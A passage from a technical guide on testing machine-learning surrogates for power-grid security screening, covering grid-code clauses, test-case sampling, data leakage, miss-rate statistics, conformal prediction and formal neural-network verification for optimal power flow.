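W, or "weak until", means that the plant stays connected until the voltage crosses the curve, and indefinitely if it never does. Cases in which the voltage crosses the curve immediately are almost useless as tests, since the plant may then disconnect. The informative traces stay just above the curve. The test also needs the operator's stated short-circuit strength before and after the fault, the plant's output before the fault, and a numerical definition of "operating stably". Laboratory and simulation procedures for these tests are covered under the testing of controllers.

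In North America, PRC-024 restricts the protection settings that could trip a generator during voltage and frequency disturbances, while PRC-029 requires inverter-based plants, such as solar farms and batteries, to ride through those disturbances.

The European Commission's *Network code on requirements for grid connection of generators* (2026), a draft dated 8 July, would repeal Regulation 2016/631, the current European rule. Comments on the draft closed on 25 August, according to Europalov's *Nettkode om nettilknytning av generatorer (revisjon)* (2026), a Norwegian page that tracks it. The repeal would not change the UK's separate copy of the 2016 code, so a manufacturer selling one controller in both markets could face two sets of rules. Each test should record the version and jurisdiction of the clause it is based on.

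### Choices the operator has to make

The contingency list is the most important of these choices, because a model can satisfy every inequality without being tested on a critical outage. The European Commission's regulation distinguishes the loss of a single branch or injection from an exceptional contingency, which is the loss of several components from a common cause. Operators must add an exceptional contingency to the list when its effect would be severe, or when weather or operating conditions make it much more likely.

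Suppose lines 1 and 2 hang on the same towers. On a calm day, the contingency list might contain only single outages, and the secure transfer limit is 450 MW. When a storm approaches, the list also includes the loss of both lines, and the limit falls to 150 MW. A surrogate trained on the calm-day list would still label 400 MW safe, so the list has to be an input to the model or a condition on its use. For planning studies, NERC's TPL-001 fixes much more in advance, with a table of event categories and the performance required after each.

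NERC's FAC-008 requires equipment owners to document how they calculate ratings and lets them base a rating on particular, average or real-time weather conditions. A test that uses a single summer rating can be too strict in winter and too lenient during a heat wave. If ratings change during operation, the test set should include the lowest and highest values and cases where the latest rating arrives late.

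Adding a tolerance to a test moves the limit. A 1% allowance on line 3 raises its rating from 150 to 151.5 MW and the secure transfer to 454.5 MW. Reference simulators have numerical error, so some allowance can be justified, but it should make the test stricter for a model that outputs "safe". Cases that fall within the simulator's error of the limit can go into a separate group, so that nobody counts them as correct "safe" answers.

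### Stating the input domain

A test result holds only over the input domain, and defining that domain takes more than a range for total demand. For the three-line surrogate, the definition might include transfers from 0 to 600 MW, ratings of line 3 from 130 to 150 MW, voltages at both ends, the battery's available power, the contingency list and the age of the newest measurement.

Topology is harder because it has no natural range. A team can list each permitted arrangement or write a rule, such as "the normal grid with at most one branch out of service and every node still connected". The rule also has to cover substations, because the regulation's definition of topology includes circuit breaker and isolator positions. Splitting a busbar therefore creates a new topology even if every line stays in service.

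Planned maintenance changes what an N-1 test must cover. Under Article 34, contingency analysis starts from the relevant topology, which in operational planning includes planned outages. If line 1 is out for repair, the model must still handle the loss of line 2. Tests therefore need to include pairs of outages, because removing one branch at a time from the complete grid misses this case.

Training data often cover less than this. Puech and colleagues found that most existing data sets vary topology only slightly, for instance by removing one or two components, and many keep line parameters fixed. OPF data sets contain only operating points that satisfy every limit in the calculation, and most power-flow data sets also start from such points. A screening model trained on these data sets may therefore have had very few examples of the operating points it must label "unsafe".

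A rule can also admit rare cases that behave differently from the rest. Huang and colleagues tested a learned power-flow model on a 25,000-node grid, first complete and then with one random branch open. The mean angle error stayed at 0.0038 degrees, but the largest error rose from 0.072 to 28.4 degrees. In one of the 56 single-outage cases, the open branch had left a few nodes only weakly connected. The largest voltage error reached 0.089 per unit, more than half the width of the permitted band at 400 kV. The team had also discarded cases in which the reference simulator did not converge or the lowest voltage fell below 0.85 per unit. Excluding these cases makes the comparisons clean, but the results do not cover the stressed states an operator may care about most. A domain statement should list such filters alongside the ranges.

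### When "feasible" does not mean compliant

Research papers often call an operating point feasible when it meets limits chosen for the experiment, which may be sensible for comparing models but differ from any grid code. In one of their four tasks, Huang and colleagues had a model generate operating points for a requested demand level. They counted a request as successful if at least one proposed point converged in the reference simulator and met the voltage criterion.

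| Criterion | Permitted voltage (per unit) | Nodes allowed outside |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation, Continental Europe, 300–400 kV | 0.90–1.05 | None, apart from agreed temporary ranges |
| Huang and colleagues, generation task, synthetic and 2,000-node grids | 0.85–1.10 | None |
| Huang and colleagues, generation task, 3,120-node grid | Limits in the test case for each node | Up to 3 |
| Huang and colleagues, voltage-correction task | Lower limit 0.92 or 0.93; upper limit 1.08 to 1.15, depending on the grid | None |

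The model succeeded on 56 of 60 requests on the 2,000-node grid and all 50 on the 3,120-node grid, but these figures do not measure code compliance. A 400 kV node at 0.86 per unit would pass the first criterion although it is 16 kV below the European minimum. On the larger grid, an operating point could pass with three nodes outside their limits, whereas under Article 18 of the EU regulation a single violated limit puts a real grid in the emergency state. The success criterion also does not test line loading or what happens after a further contingency. For the paper's N-1 results on this task, the team opened one branch before the model generated the operating point.

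The choices have a reasonable explanation. The unmodified 3,120-node test case already has three nodes outside their limits, so a strict rule would reject even the starting point. The paper is stricter than the European code on voltage correction, where its lower limit is 0.93 rather than 0.90. It does not claim compliance, and a utility would be mistaken to read "feasible" in its abstract as "compliant".

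The way a paper counts violations can widen the gap. Puech and colleagues found that some studies report the size of violations, while others report how many exceed a threshold. Some average over nodes, while others take the maximum or score the whole grid. If 3 of 3,120 nodes violate a limit, 99.9% of the nodes comply but the grid as a whole does not. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) gives both kinds of figure for an agent that repairs contingency cases. The agent reduced total violations by 52.3% and fully repaired 17 of 39 cases, but the 22 it did not fully repair matter most to an operator.

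A utility that wants to use a machine-learning model should run its own tests, translated from grid-code clauses, on the model's raw outputs. If the developer has published only averages, the utility will have to rerun the cases.

### Clauses that need judgement

Some duties cannot be fully turned into tests. The European Commission's regulation requires operators to choose the most effective and economically efficient remedial actions and to activate them as close as possible to real time, while considering the risk that an action fails. A program can rank actions by cost or compute how much each relieves a line, but someone has to decide how much extra risk is acceptable in order to wait another ten minutes. Another clause requires operators to coordinate with affected plants "to the extent possible" once the grid has left the normal and alert states.

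There seems to be no standard method for reviewing a learned model against such clauses. A sensible first step is to separate out the parts that a program can check. For a proposed redispatch, the program can confirm that the generators are available, that the action would finish in time and that the system would stay within its operating limits afterward. A named engineer remains responsible for the parts it can't check. Experienced operators can also compare the model's proposals with operators' proposals for past cases, without knowing which is which. Disagreements are useful evidence, but agreement may only show that the model has copied existing habits.

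For some decisions that depend on judgement, the regulation requires reasons. Operators that use remedial actions outside the standard categories must report and justify them to the regulator at least once a year. Regional security coordinators, which recommend actions to several operators, must report how often operators refuse those recommendations and why. A utility can keep the same kind of record for a machine-learning model that recommends actions, including the recommendations staff accepted, because a log of refusals alone would not show whether anyone examined the rest.

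Restricting the model's role is often a better way to handle coordination. If a switching action affects a neighbouring grid, the operator has to assess its impact together with the neighbour, and a model that acts within seconds leaves no time for that. The utility can either agree a list of permitted actions with the neighbour in advance or block the model from any action that affects the neighbour's grid. A program can enforce the list, but engineers on both sides still have to judge which actions belong on it.

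## Building test cases and estimating how often violations are missed

A test translated from a grid-code clause still needs operating points to run on, and the measured miss rate depends on which ones the team picks. The three-line surrogate discussed earlier predicts flows 3% too low, so it wrongly labels transfers between 450 and 464 MW safe. If the unsafe test cases are spread evenly between 450 and 600 MW, the surrogate misses 9% of them. If they are spread evenly between 450 and 470 MW, it misses 70%, and if they are all above 500 MW, it misses none. Each figure is correct for its test set, but it predicts next year's misses only if the test cases resemble the transfers that will occur.

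### Where the operating points come from

Recorded snapshots are the obvious starting point, because their loads, generation and switch positions actually occurred together, but they contain few violations because operators work hard to avoid them. *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment* (Giraud, Charles and colleagues, 2025) points out that most recorded operating points are stable, and *Efficient Database Generation for Data-driven Security Assessment of Power Systems* (2018) gives the same reason for using simulated data. On the three-line grid, many of the year's 350 or so violations would also come from the same few hot afternoons.

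Some of the hardest cases may also drop out of the records before anyone tests a model on them. *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* (Cerar, Sodin and colleagues, 2026) uses seven months of hourly states from ELES, the Slovenian transmission operator. The simulation campaign that produced the data attempted 5,136 states, and 707 ended in errors, including failed convergence and unexpected topologies. The remaining states therefore probably underrepresent irregular conditions on the grid.

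A team can add operating points by varying loads and generation in a simulator. For a standard test grid with 39 buses (nodes), Cerar and colleagues drew an overall loading factor with a standard deviation of 30%, then multiplied each load and generator setting by its own factor with a standard deviation of 10%. This gave 21,783 usable states. The individual factors are independent, whereas a real weather front cuts the output of many wind farms at once. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (Sabot, Labeau and Henneaux, 2025) gets closer to real conditions by combining weather data, a market model and a model of operators' preventive actions. Without the operator model, a test set would contain many states that no operator would have allowed.

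Cases near the limits reveal the most misses for the effort. Giraud and colleagues define the useful region as all operating points whose stability margin lies within a chosen distance of the limit, on either side. For line 3, a distance of 7 MW would mean post-outage flows from 143 to 157 MW, or transfers from 429 to 471 MW. Their algorithm starts from known points, steps towards the boundary and keeps a balance of secure and insecure cases. They designed it to produce training data, and report that a decision tree trained near the boundary also classified distant points accurately. Near-limit cases are just as useful for testing, but the team should report the miss rate for these cases separately, because a rate such as the 70% in the opening example does not predict the rate in ordinary operation.

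A random test sample of the 4,393 ELES states would leave most topologies with one case or none, because the states fell into 1,785 topologies and 1,049 of those appeared only once. These counts overstate the problem for Slovenia, since every line whose status changed belonged to a neighbouring grid. A safer approach is to list the topologies that the input domain permits, generate a minimum number of near-limit cases for each, and report the result for the worst topology alongside the average.

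### Labels, and why neighbouring hours leak

The reference simulator then labels each case. Labelling line loadings takes one AC power flow per contingency. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports about 12 milliseconds for each on a 300-bus grid. Labelling transient stability, whether generators stay in step after a large disturbance, takes much more computation. Cerar and colleagues labelled each fault with its critical clearing time, the longest it can last before generators fall out of step. They searched between 0.06 and 2 seconds, halving the interval until it was 0.01 seconds wide, which takes about eight simulations per fault. Their labels are therefore too coarse to distinguish two models whose errors on a given case differ by less than 0.01 seconds.

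The team also has to decide how to label contingencies for which the simulator fails to converge. Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*, give them a very high severity. Manoharan attributes the failures to outages that split the network and excludes those cases, although he also found that counting them as violations did not change his conclusion on the 300-bus grid. Unless an engineer has looked at the case, "unsafe" is the better label. The simulator can also be wrong when it does converge, and comparing a model with that same simulator will not reveal the error.

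Leakage means that information about the test cases reaches the model during training. It happens easily with power-grid data because the grid's state at 14:00 is often almost the same as at 13:00. If a team assigns snapshots to training and test sets at random, a model can score well by reproducing the result for the previous hour.

Cerar and colleagues measured how much this matters. They compared a retrieval method, which estimates clearing times from similar stored states, with gradient boosting, a model built from many small decision trees. Between 99.4% and 100% of the test states had a training state within three hours. When the team removed those neighbours, the mean error of retrieval rose by 76.7%, to 0.0895 seconds. The error of gradient boosting, which they retrained without the neighbours, rose by only 8.6%, to 0.0598 seconds. Retrieval had been the more accurate of the two before,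 by 7.7% in the main comparison, so the leak had reversed the ranking. (The exclusion also removed about three-quarters of the training records, so part of the 8.6% may simply come from having less data.)

The remedy is to split the data into blocks of time, training the model on some weeks and testing it on others, with a gap between them longer than grid states typically stay correlated. If staff will train the model once and use it for a year, the test block should also come after the training block. A retrieval tool that takes in new states every hour can have a milder test, because the previous hour's state would be available to it in use. When Cerar and colleagues limited such a tool to earlier states, the tool's error rose by 10% on the records it could still answer.

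All contingencies for one operating point also belong in the same block, as do all synthetic variants of one base case. Scaling the inputs can leak a little information from the test data into training if the team computes the averages from the whole data set, as Cerar and colleagues acknowledge they did.

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose a test set has one million cases and 1% of them, or 10,000, are unsafe. A model that catches 99.5% of the unsafe cases misses 50. If it also raises 500 false alarms among the 990,000 safe cases, its accuracy is 99.945%. A second model that misses 500 unsafe cases and raises 50 false alarms has the same accuracy.

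| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed violations | 50 | 500 |
| False alarms | 500 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 99.945% | 99.945% |
| Share of violations missed | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |

Model B misses ten times as many violations as model A, and even model A's miss rate is 17.5 times the 1 in 3,500 that the three-line example allowed for automatic action. Accuracy doesn't show either problem because safe cases far outnumber violations.

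Most models output a number, such as the predicted flow on line 3, and the team chooses the value that triggers an alarm. Suppose the surrogate's errors now range up to 3% in either direction. With the alarm at 150 MW, the surrogate can miss violations at transfers up to 464 MW. Lowering the alarm to 145.5 MW removes those misses, but false alarms can then begin at a transfer of 424 MW, below the secure limit of 450 MW. Staff would either give up as much as 26 MW of cheap power or learn to ignore the alarm. The team should choose the alarm level on separate data, keep it fixed, and report the rates of missed violations and false alarms at that level.

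### How many cases are enough

Finding no misses in a test does not show that the miss rate is zero. Suppose the model misses each violation with an unknown probability p, and the team finds k misses in n independent violations. The probability of finding k misses or fewer is:

P(K ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. This probability shrinks as p grows, and the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of p at which it equals a chosen level δ. With δ = 5%, if the true p were above the bound, a result at least this good would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound will therefore be too low in at most 5% of tests, which is what "95% confidence" means here.

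With no misses, only the first term remains, so (1 − p)ⁿ = δ and

n = ln δ / ln(1 − p)

Manoharan uses this formula to size his samples, and finds that 45 clean checks support a rate below 5% at 90% confidence. Control rooms need far lower rates. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes 29,956 independent cases without a single miss. Each miss pushes the number up:

| Misses found | Cases needed to show less than 1 in 3,500 | Cases needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
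|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,484 | 29,956 |
| 1 | about 16,600 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 22,000 | about 63,000 |

A model has to be much better than the pass mark to pass reliably. One with a true miss rate of 1 in 100,000 still has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 29,956 cases. If the team wants to test five versions and keep whichever passes, it can allow for the repeated attempts by dividing the 5% equally among the versions, so that each is tested at 1%. For the 1 in 3,500 mark, this raises the requirement from 10,484 to 16,116 clean cases per version.

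The failure rate should also specify whether it is measured per decision or per violation. A model that makes one decision every five minutes makes 105,120 a year, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 decisions allows about ten failures a year. If the rate is instead 1 in 10,000 violations, and 2% of decisions involve a violation, it allows about one miss every five years. The number of test cases must be calculated on the same basis. A random sample of 29,956 decisions would contain only about 600 violations, and catching all of them supports a miss rate below 1 in 200 violations, not 1 in 10,000.

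### Consecutive snapshots count for less

The formula holds only if each case is an independent trial. If the transfer sits at 460 MW for three hours, a surrogate will probably either miss the violation at all 36 five-minute snapshots or catch it at all 36. A little over 100 days of such snapshots provide 29,956 cases, but if each three-hour stretch counts as one trial, there are only 832 trials. With no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is then about 1 in 280.

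How long grid conditions stay similar has to be measured from data. In the ELES archive, topologies that appeared more than once typically came and went within about three hours, but a heat wave can keep a grid in much the same condition for a week. To account for this, a team can space its test cases further apart or resample whole blocks of time when it computes the uncertainty. Cerar and colleagues kept all contingencies from one state together when they resampled, which matters because their 322,823 ELES records come from only 4,393 states. Resampling whole topologies instead widened the 95% interval for retrieval's small accuracy advantage from 0.0029–0.0056 seconds to 0.0023–0.0061 seconds.

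At 350 violations a year, the three-line grid would take 30 years to produce 10,484, even if all of them were independent. Teams that need such low miss rates therefore have to create most of their violations.

### Sampling rare cases on purpose

Direct simulation of rare events quickly becomes impractical. *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026) studies faults on one phase of a line that almost always clear harmlessly but occasionally leave a distant transformer overloaded. Estimating a probability near 1 in 1,000 to within 10% would take about 100,000 direct simulations. A detailed simulation of the paper's 240-bus grid takes about half a minute to compute each simulated second, so 100,000 ten-second runs would take almost a year.

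Importance sampling draws cases of interest more often than they occur in operation and corrects for this by giving each case a weight of f/g, where f is its probability in operation and g is its probability in the test set. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of cases. Suppose violations make up 2% of real decisions but half of a test set of 10,000. Each violation has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. If the model misses 5 of the 5,000 violations, the estimate is 5 × 0.04/10,000, or 1 missed violation in 50,000 decisions. A random sample would need about 250,000 cases to include as many violations.

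The correction is only as accurate as the assumed probabilities. If violations occur on 6% of occasions in a stressed year, the true rate is three times the estimate. The sampler must also reach every region where the model fails, because a topology it never tries adds nothing to the estimate or the reported uncertainty. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) accordingly claims efficiency only "under suitable proposal families and sampling conditions". When weights differ between cases, the Clopper–Pearson formula no longer applies, because it gives every miss equal weight.

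Almada and colleagues choose their sampling distribution with the cross-entropy method. They run a batch of simulations, pick out the ones with the longest overloads, shift the sampling towards similar cases and repeat. They then estimate the probability from a fresh batch. To keep the computation manageable, they replace the detailed simulator with a simplified model calibrated against it. The probabilities therefore apply to the simplified model, and they recommend studying the selected cases in detail.

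Much smaller probabilities can be estimated when the dangerous region has a simple mathematical form. *Importance sampling the union of rare events* (Owen, Maximov and Chertkov, 2017) estimates probabilities below 10⁻²² from 10,000 samples, for a problem with 5,772 limits. It assumes that the differences in voltage angle between connected nodes follow a Gaussian distribution. An estimate this small depends almost entirely on that assumption, since no grid has run long enough to check it. The method also samples directly from the region where each limit is violated, so it requires a description of those regions, which nobody has for the errors of a neural network.

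Sabot and colleagues combine biased samples with unbiased ones and provide statistical indicators for how many of each to run. Keeping some unbiased samples seems wise for testing learned models too, because these samples can reveal failures in regions that the biased sampler missed.

Teams should also check what a sampling guarantee covers. Mai and colleagues train a generator to propose severe combinations of outages. If each proposal is severe with probability at least q, the chance that B independent proposals include no severe combination is at most (1 − q)ᴮ. With q = 0.9 and three proposals, that chance is at most 1 in 1,000. This bound only concerns finding at least one severe combination, so a grid with forty of them could still have 39 that nobody has examined. The paper's separate theorem on covering the worst cases appears to contain a slip. It implies that a generator that perfectly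 copied the true distribution would place nearly all its samples in the worst 1% of cases, for example, when by definition only 1% of them would fall there.

### Error margins from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a safety margin for its next prediction. Suppose the team holds back 999 cases and records how far each predicted flow fell below the true one. It sorts these shortfalls and takes the 990th smallest, say 6 MW. If the surrogate predicts 146 MW on line 3, the upper bound on the flow is 152 MW and the alarm sounds. If the new case is drawn the same way as the held-back ones, its shortfall is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990.

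This method works for any model, though a poor model gets a wide margin. *Safe Navigation in Dynamic Environments Using Data-Driven Koopman Operators and Conformal Prediction* (2025), a robotics paper that defines the method concisely, identifies the method's only assumption as exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the data leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Hourly grid states are not exchangeable because they have daily cycles, seasons and long stretches of similar conditions.

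Even with exchangeable data, the 99% is an average over all cases. If 2% of cases are violations, the 1% of cases in which the margin is too small could all be violations, and the model would miss half of the violations. The team can calibrate on violations alone, but it would then need at least 3,499 of them to support a miss rate of 1 in 3,500.

Manoharan shows that the guarantee can fail badly when conditions change. He calibrated a screen on past data so that no more than 15% of the contingencies it skipped would cause an overload. The screen used a fast linear calculation rather than a neural network, but the calibration works the same way. Under heavier loads, the rate stayed within 15% on a 300-bus grid but reached 50% to 86% on grids with 118 and 1,354 buses. In the stressed conditions on the largest grid, every contingency caused an overload, but the linear calculation predicted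 no overload for 97% of them. Continually adjusting the threshold helped but could not bring the rate below about 50%, because no threshold can separate contingencies that cause overloads from those that don't when their scores overlap.

Changing the dispatch method had a milder effect. When Manoharan replaced proportional dispatch with a cheaper method that ignored contingencies, the calibrated screen's miss rate on the 300-bus grid reached 16.6%. As a remedy, he proposes a run-time check that keeps testing a random sample during operation.

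Another option is to reweight the calibration cases to match the new conditions. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that this requires reliable information on how much more or less likely each case has become, and instead proposes choosing calibration data that match the system's long-run behaviour from the start. That may suit a system with stable operating patterns, but an operator facing a new data centre or dispatch method has neither this information nor a long record of operation under the new conditions.

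### A screen that can decline to answer

The retrieval method that Cerar and colleagues tested avoids some of these problems by giving no estimate when it finds no comparable case for a fault. It refers those states to full simulation. Otherwise, it gives a weighted average of the clearing times of stored states with exactly the same line topology.

On the synthetic 39-bus grid, where the topology never changes, the library-based method could answer 99.9996% of about a million records. On the ELES data it could answer 73.47%, or 56.34% when limited to earlier states. When the library was frozen at each of nine dates, at most 2.84% of later states matched the topology of an earlier state. A utility can calculate this kind of coverage from time stamps and switch positions before training a model.

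The team then used the estimates to screen states, sending a state to full simulation if any fault had an estimated clearing time below 200 milliseconds or had no estimate.

| | 39-bus grid | ELES |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states | 5,908 | 2,740 |
| Share of unsafe states caught | 94.47% | 97.52% |
| Share of all states referred | 27.49% | 81.27% |

The ELES screen caught a larger share of the unsafe states mainly because it referred so many. Referring 81.27% of states at random would have caught about 81% of the unsafe ones. The screen still missed 68 unsafe states, or 1 in 40, and sent over half of the safe ones to full simulation. In a separate comparison at the same workload, gradient boosting did about as well, catching 96.42% of unsafe states compared with the screen's 96.82%. "Unsafe" here refers to the 200-millisecond threshold, so the figures do not mean that Slovenia's grid was in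 danger most of the time. At 100 milliseconds no ELES state was unsafe, so the test provides no evidence about the most urgent cases.

Cerar and colleagues also tested seven signals that might warn of a poor estimate. Distance to the nearest stored state ranked the errors best on ELES, but on the 39-bus grid it did slightly worse than no ranking. An operator should therefore test any such signal on its own grid before relying on it.

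### A "verification" step made of samples

Han, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, train neural networks to recognise when a microgrid (a small local grid) will settle after a minor disturbance. For the microgrids, the step they call verification tests samples and does not prove that the networks are always right. In each round, they draw 20,000 cases that the networks classify as stable and calculate whether each one is. They add any counterexamples to the training data for the next round. Once a round produces none, they test the networks on 40,000 new cases and keep any counterexamples out of the training data. On a 123-bus microgrid, the networks passed this second test in round 412.

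A single test of 40,000 cases with no false "stable" results would put the rate of such errors below about 1 in 13,350 at 95% confidence. But the team kept training and testing until the networks passed. If a hundred rounds had reached the 40,000-case test, dividing the 5% chance of error among them would weaken the bound to about 1 in 5,300. A further sample of the same size, drawn for the final comparison, also showed no false "stable" results. These bounds apply only to the range of settings from which the samples came.

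Much of this success comes from caution. On the 123-bus microgrid, the networks recognised only about 16% of the stable cases, although an analytical method recognised fewer than 7%. For a separate stability function meant for transmission grids, Han and colleagues use a mathematical solver that covers every input in a range on small systems, but rely on samples for larger ones.

The results also depended on topology. When neural networks trained on a 4-bus microgrid were tested on the 123-bus one, only 7% of the cases they classified as stable were actually stable. Those trained on the 123-bus microgrid never classified an unstable case as stable on the two smaller microgrids. They also avoided this error on 40 of the 42 topologies the team created by removing one bus at a time from the 123-bus microgrid, but made it in some cases on the other two. Ruling out such errors across the whole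 input domain requires a proof.

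## Proving bounds for every input in a range

To prove that a property holds for every input in a domain, a verifier (the program that attempts the proof) calculates with ranges of values instead of single values.

### A network with two neurons

Suppose a surrogate proposes a dispatch for a town whose load d can be anything from 0 to 100 MW. Under that dispatch, the predicted flow on the line to the town, in MW, is:

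F(d) = 0.5d + max(0, d − 40) − 1.8 × max(0, d − 70)

The line is rated at 63 MW. Each max(0, …) term is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common type of neuron that outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged.

A team that tests the network at every 20 MW of load gets flows of 0, 10, 20, 50, 62 and 56 MW. All are below the rating, so the network passes. But the flow peaks between two test points, at 65 MW for a load of 70 MW, and exceeds the rating at every load from about 68.7 to 76.7 MW.

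The simplest way to cover the whole range is to bound each term separately and add up the bounds. The first term is at most 50, the second at most 60 and the third at most 0, so the flow cannot exceed 110 MW. This interval bound is correct but very loose, because it treats the terms as independent. The first two peak at a load of 100 MW, where the third is −54 rather than 0.

A linear relaxation keeps the connection by replacing each neuron with a straight line in d. The first neuron adds to the flow, so its line must never fall below the neuron's output. The lowest line that works is 0.6d, which rises from 0 to 60 over the range. The second neuron reduces the flow, so its line must never rise above the neuron's output. Any line s(d − 70) with a slope s between 0 and 1 will do. Together they give:

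F(d) ≤ 0.5d + 0.6d − 1.8s(d − 70) = (1.1 − 1.8s)d + 126s

A straight line peaks at one end of its range, so the verifier only has to check loads of 0 and 100 MW. A slope of 0 gives 110 MW again, and a slope of 1 gives 126 MW. The best choice is 11/18, which makes the line flat at 77 MW. That is above the rating, but the verifier has not shown that any load breaks the limit, so the question remains undecided.

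Splitting the range at 70 MW gives the exact maximum flow. Below 70 MW, the second neuron is always off and the tightest upper line for the first rises from 0 to 30, so the flow is at most 35 + 30 = 65 MW. Above 70 MW, both neurons are on and F(d) is exactly 86 − 0.3d, which is also at most 65 MW. The flow reaches 65 MW at a load of 70 MW, so this load is a counterexample.

| Method | Upper bound on flow (MW) | Rating 63 MW | Rating 70 MW | Rating 80 MW |
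|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 110 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Best linear relaxation | 77 | Undecided | Undecided | Proved |
| Split at 70 MW | 65 | Refuted | Proved | Proved |

With a rating of 70 MW the network is safe, but the two cruder methods cannot show it.

### How verifiers handle larger networks

Mixed-integer encoding gives each neuron a switch b, which is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. In the example, the second neuron's input always lies between −70 and 30, so its output z has to satisfy four conditions:

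- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ d − 70
- z ≤ 30b
- z ≤ d − 70 + 70(1 − b)

Setting b to 0 forces z to be 0, and setting b to 1 forces z to equal d − 70. A general-purpose optimisation program then searches all loads and switch settings for the highest flow. If it finishes, it returns exactly 65 MW, along with the load that causes it. The search can be slow because 150 neurons have 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, on/off patterns. The program can rule out most of them without trying them, but only if the constants are tight. Using −1,000 and 1,000 instead of −70 and 30 would also give a correct result, but the search would usually take much longer.

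Bound propagation, the approach behind the CROWN family of methods, applies the linear relaxation layer by layer until a single linear function of the inputs bounds the output. The verifier can find the maximum of that function quickly, even with hundreds of loads, by setting each load with a positive coefficient to its maximum and every other load to its minimum. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions. Plain CROWN chooses slopes such as s by a fixed rule, α-CROWN searches for the best ones, and β-CROWN also splits neurons into on and off cases. GenBaB extends the splitting to curved functions, such as the products of voltage and current in AC power flow.

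Repeated splitting is called branch and bound. The verifier discards every part of the range where the bound is below the limit and splits the others again. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once. The program it describes returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", which correspond to proved, refuted and undecided. Given unlimited time, splitting would resolve every undecided case, but the verifier often runs out of time on large networks.

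### Exact worst cases for DC optimal power flow

The first worst-case guarantees for OPF surrogates came from Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*. They trained networks to solve DC-OPF on seven grids and let each load vary separately between 60% and 100% of its maximum. Using the mixed-integer encoding, they calculated the largest violation of any generator or line limit, then compared it with the worst case in 100,000 samples. The results for line overloads on four of the grids, averaged over five networks each, were:

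| Buses | Worst overload in samples (MW) | Calculated worst case (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 57 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 57-bus grid, this proves that no combination of loads in the range overloads a line. On the 118-bus grid, the worst-case overload was 33 times the largest in the samples. A sampling bound on how often violations occur does not limit how large a rare one might be.

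The samples missed these cases because the worst ones lie at the edges of the input domain. The 118-bus grid has 99 loads. If the worst case requires every load to be in the tenth of its range nearest a particular end, a random sample that draws each load independently has a 1 in 10⁹⁹ chance of landing there. This also suggests training the network on a wider range than it will meet in use. On three grids, Venzke and colleagues cut every worst-case measure to less than a fifth of its original value by restricting loads to between 68% and 92% of their maximum.

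To speed up the calculation, the team fixed the switches of neurons that had never changed state in the samples, on average 56.5% of the neurons. The search could therefore overlook an untested load that would change the state of one of them. The guarantee is fully rigorous only if separate bounds show that the fixed neurons cannot change state anywhere in the input domain.

Later researchers tried to reduce the worst case as well as measure it. In 2022, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis built mixed-integer verification into training, but Giraud and colleagues report that this required several networks and a computationally demanding optimisation at every step. The same year, Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis included the AC equations in the calculation in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*. In 2023, Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis moved verification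 of power-system models onto graphics processors.

Nellikkath, Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow*, combined the two main methods. They used CROWN to tighten the constants in the mixed-integer encoding, and a gradient search to find bad combinations of loads quickly. After up to five hours of computing, they had these results for DC-OPF, as percentages of line capacity:

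| Buses | Worst overload in data set | Worst overload found by search | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 793 | 20.87 | 36.16 | 64.27 |
| 1,354 | 1.50 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 2,869 | 17.02 | 42.45 | 123.54 |

On the largest grid, the worst overload is between 42% and 124%. That range is wide, but it already answers the operator's main question, because a worst overload of at least 42% shows that the network can overload a line.

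These networks clip each generator's output to its permitted range, so they cannot break generator limits, but the clipped outputs may not add up to demand. On the 300-bus grid, where no line can overload, generation and demand can still differ by 14.4% of the maximum load. The dispatch is unusable until someone makes up that difference, and doing so changes the line flows.

### Two designs for the AC problem

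Giraud and colleagues came closest to proofs that an operator could use, because they verified surrogates for full AC-OPF. They compared two designs on grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, with loads between 60% and 100% of nominal.

Their "power" network predicts the power output and voltage setting of each generator. A conventional power-flow program then calculates the rest of the grid's state, so power balances whenever the program converges. But the verifier cannot carry bounds through an iterative program, so the proofs cover only the generator settings, not line flows or voltages elsewhere.

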